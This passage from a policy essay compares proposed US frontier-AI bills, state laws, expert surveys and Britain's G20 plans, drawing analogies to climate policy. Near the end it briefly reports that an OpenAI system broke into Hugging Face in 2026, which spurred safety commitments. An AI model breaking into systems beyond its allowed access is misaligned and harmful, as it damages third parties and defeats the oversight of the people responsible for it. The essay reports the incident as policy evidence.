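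Senate negotiators offered a different bargain in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would have overridden state AI laws but also given the federal government power to block unsafe models, which neither California nor New York has. Companies might then have faced stricter rules than before, even with state laws overridden. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to set binding standards and keep the states' right to add to them. The groups called these safeguards the "minimum threshold" for a federal law.

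### The bills of December 2026

By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The table compares the bills with the measures already adopted.

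| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the government could do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Company accord | Voluntary | Nothing under the accord itself |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect | Test it before release, if the developer agrees |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Require incident reports and seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027 | Require incident reports and seek fines |
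| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Block it, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Refuse to approve its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Block it, or limit how fast a company's models improve |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI, the government's AI testing office, could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This would give the government legal power to impose pacing, which the low-regret proposals would leave for later.

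The history of the FRONTIER Act is evidence against the idea that low-regret measures limit what governments do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Obernolte and Trahan turned the core of their June draft into a bill in seven weeks. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place, so the modest proposal led to one that leaves more room for stronger measures. But the revision may have reduced support for the bill. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking.

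Companies may also promote a weak law to avoid a strong one. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation. He also thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it already was. His worry fits the experiments in which a modest option reduced support for a stronger one, but members of Congress still proposed stricter bills within seven weeks.

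Eleven AI bills cleared committee this summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The president's preference for voluntary measures could therefore become a limit on the whole federal government, even if most members of Congress want more.

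### Are strict rules realistic?

The best evidence for starting with voluntary measures comes from *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), in which RAND researchers asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to judge 11 kinds of measures. The experts judged voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and they became more skeptical about the feasibility of most measures over the study's three rounds.

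If the experts were right, modest measures aren't displacing stronger ones, which would have failed anyway. Governments and companies would then do better to adopt the measures they can, such as legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

However, the experts answered in January and February 2025, before California passed SB 53 and more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. Their forecast could still prove correct, since no comprehensive federal law has passed, but the bills of December 2026 are reason to give it less weight. A low rating is also ambiguous, because the experts considered both whether a measure was desirable and whether it was feasible. It could mean that a mandate would do harm and should stay off the agenda, or that it would work but needs more political support to pass.

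Advocates can also make a measure less feasible by treating it as hopeless. If everyone who wants mandatory audits asks only for voluntary ones because they assume Congress would reject mandatory ones, legislators will hear little demand for mandatory audits. The coalition that wrote to the Senate avoided this problem. It called the voluntary commitments a step forward but still asked for binding rules.

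### Principles before law in Britain

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue an agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. That order, with international principles first, resembles the one in the climate talks.

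Britain has a good reason to seek an agreement first, because the leading AI developers are mostly American and a British law might have little influence on how they train their models. But waiting for other governments can also be an excuse for delay, and general principles don't always lead to binding limits as quickly as they did for the ozone layer. If the British government set a date for introducing its bill, whatever happened at the G20, the principles would look much more like a first step.

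### How AI differs from climate change

AI changes much faster than the climate or the energy system, so waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time to act. Suppose the first convincing warning comes 12 months before a serious harm, and Congress passes a law like the SAFE AI Act on the day of the warning. Most of the bill's measures take 18 months to start, so they would begin six months after the harm. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

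Fast change also means fast learning, which in Kolstad's climate model was a reason to do less at first. But learning helps only if a government can act in time on what it learns. That is the best argument for the low-regret proposals to expand CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement to test models before release works only as well as the agency can keep up with new releases. Hiring testers now would therefore make a licensing law more practical later, whereas a government could pay for Green Lights for years and be no better prepared to enforce a carbon limit.

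The small number of companies makes strict rules easier to enforce. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers, while carbon dioxide comes from millions of vehicles, buildings and factories. The institute suggests that with so few developers to inspect, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But having few companies also makes a voluntary agreement easier to reach, and in experiments on private regulation, voluntary programs weakened demand for strict rules most when a whole industry took part.

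Some AI companies also ask for regulation, which the Global Climate Coalition never did. OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS, and in December 2026 its leaders called for standards to keep people in control of AI. But AI companies have no substitute product to sell, unlike the chemical companies that supported the ozone fund. A company can also support regulation in general while lobbying for a weak version, so the bill it supports is better evidence of its position than its statements about regulation.

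Governments have no unit for AI risk comparable to tons of carbon. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but companies can build more capable models without using more of it. For this reason, much AI policy consists of duties to test, publish and report, which make exaggerated claims of progress harder to expose. In 2000 the national emissions inventory showed that Clinton's voluntary plan had missed its target. No similar total will show whether the company accord has made AI safer, so it could be judged a success because six companies hired auditors. A common unit doesn't guarantee honest figures, though, as the CFC cuts in the 1991 forecast showed.

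AI incidents are already giving governments evidence climate negotiators didn't have. In 2026, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Duball credits that incident with setting off the push for safety that led to the accord. Anthropic's visa applications led to the reporting order within a day. Incidents can partly serve as triggers, even when officials haven't written any into a policy.

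But relying on incidents is risky because a large one may come before any small ones. Governments can also learn from small failures only if companies report them. And officials tend to fix the problem they have just seen. The reporting order, for example, addresses unauthorized use of computer systems and would do little about a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

### Could strict early rules do lasting harm?

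Some people resist stronger measures because they think bad rules would be hard to undo. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent checks on AI, warned against writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place". He supported the original FRONTIER Act because it relied on competing outside verifiers. AI rules can become outdated quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had helped make an earlier House report's legislative proposals obsolete.

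Strict rules might also strengthen the companies they are supposed to restrain, because a large developer can afford a long approval process more easily than a new competitor can. If CAISI had too few staff, it might take months to decide on any model, safe or dangerous, or it might approve everything to clear the backlog. Trump worries instead that limits would help China win a race with no "second place".

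These are good reasons to prepare before requiring a license for every model, and to let detailed rules expire unless Congress renews them. The Great American AI Act would have limited preemption to three years, and Congress could do the same for technical standards. The objections are much weaker against an emergency power to stop one dangerous model. Such a power costs companies little while unused, and it doesn't lock in any technical standard. A president could misuse it against a disfavored company, so a court would need to review its use. With court review, the power might itself count as a low-regret measure, even though it would go further than anything the White House has accepted.
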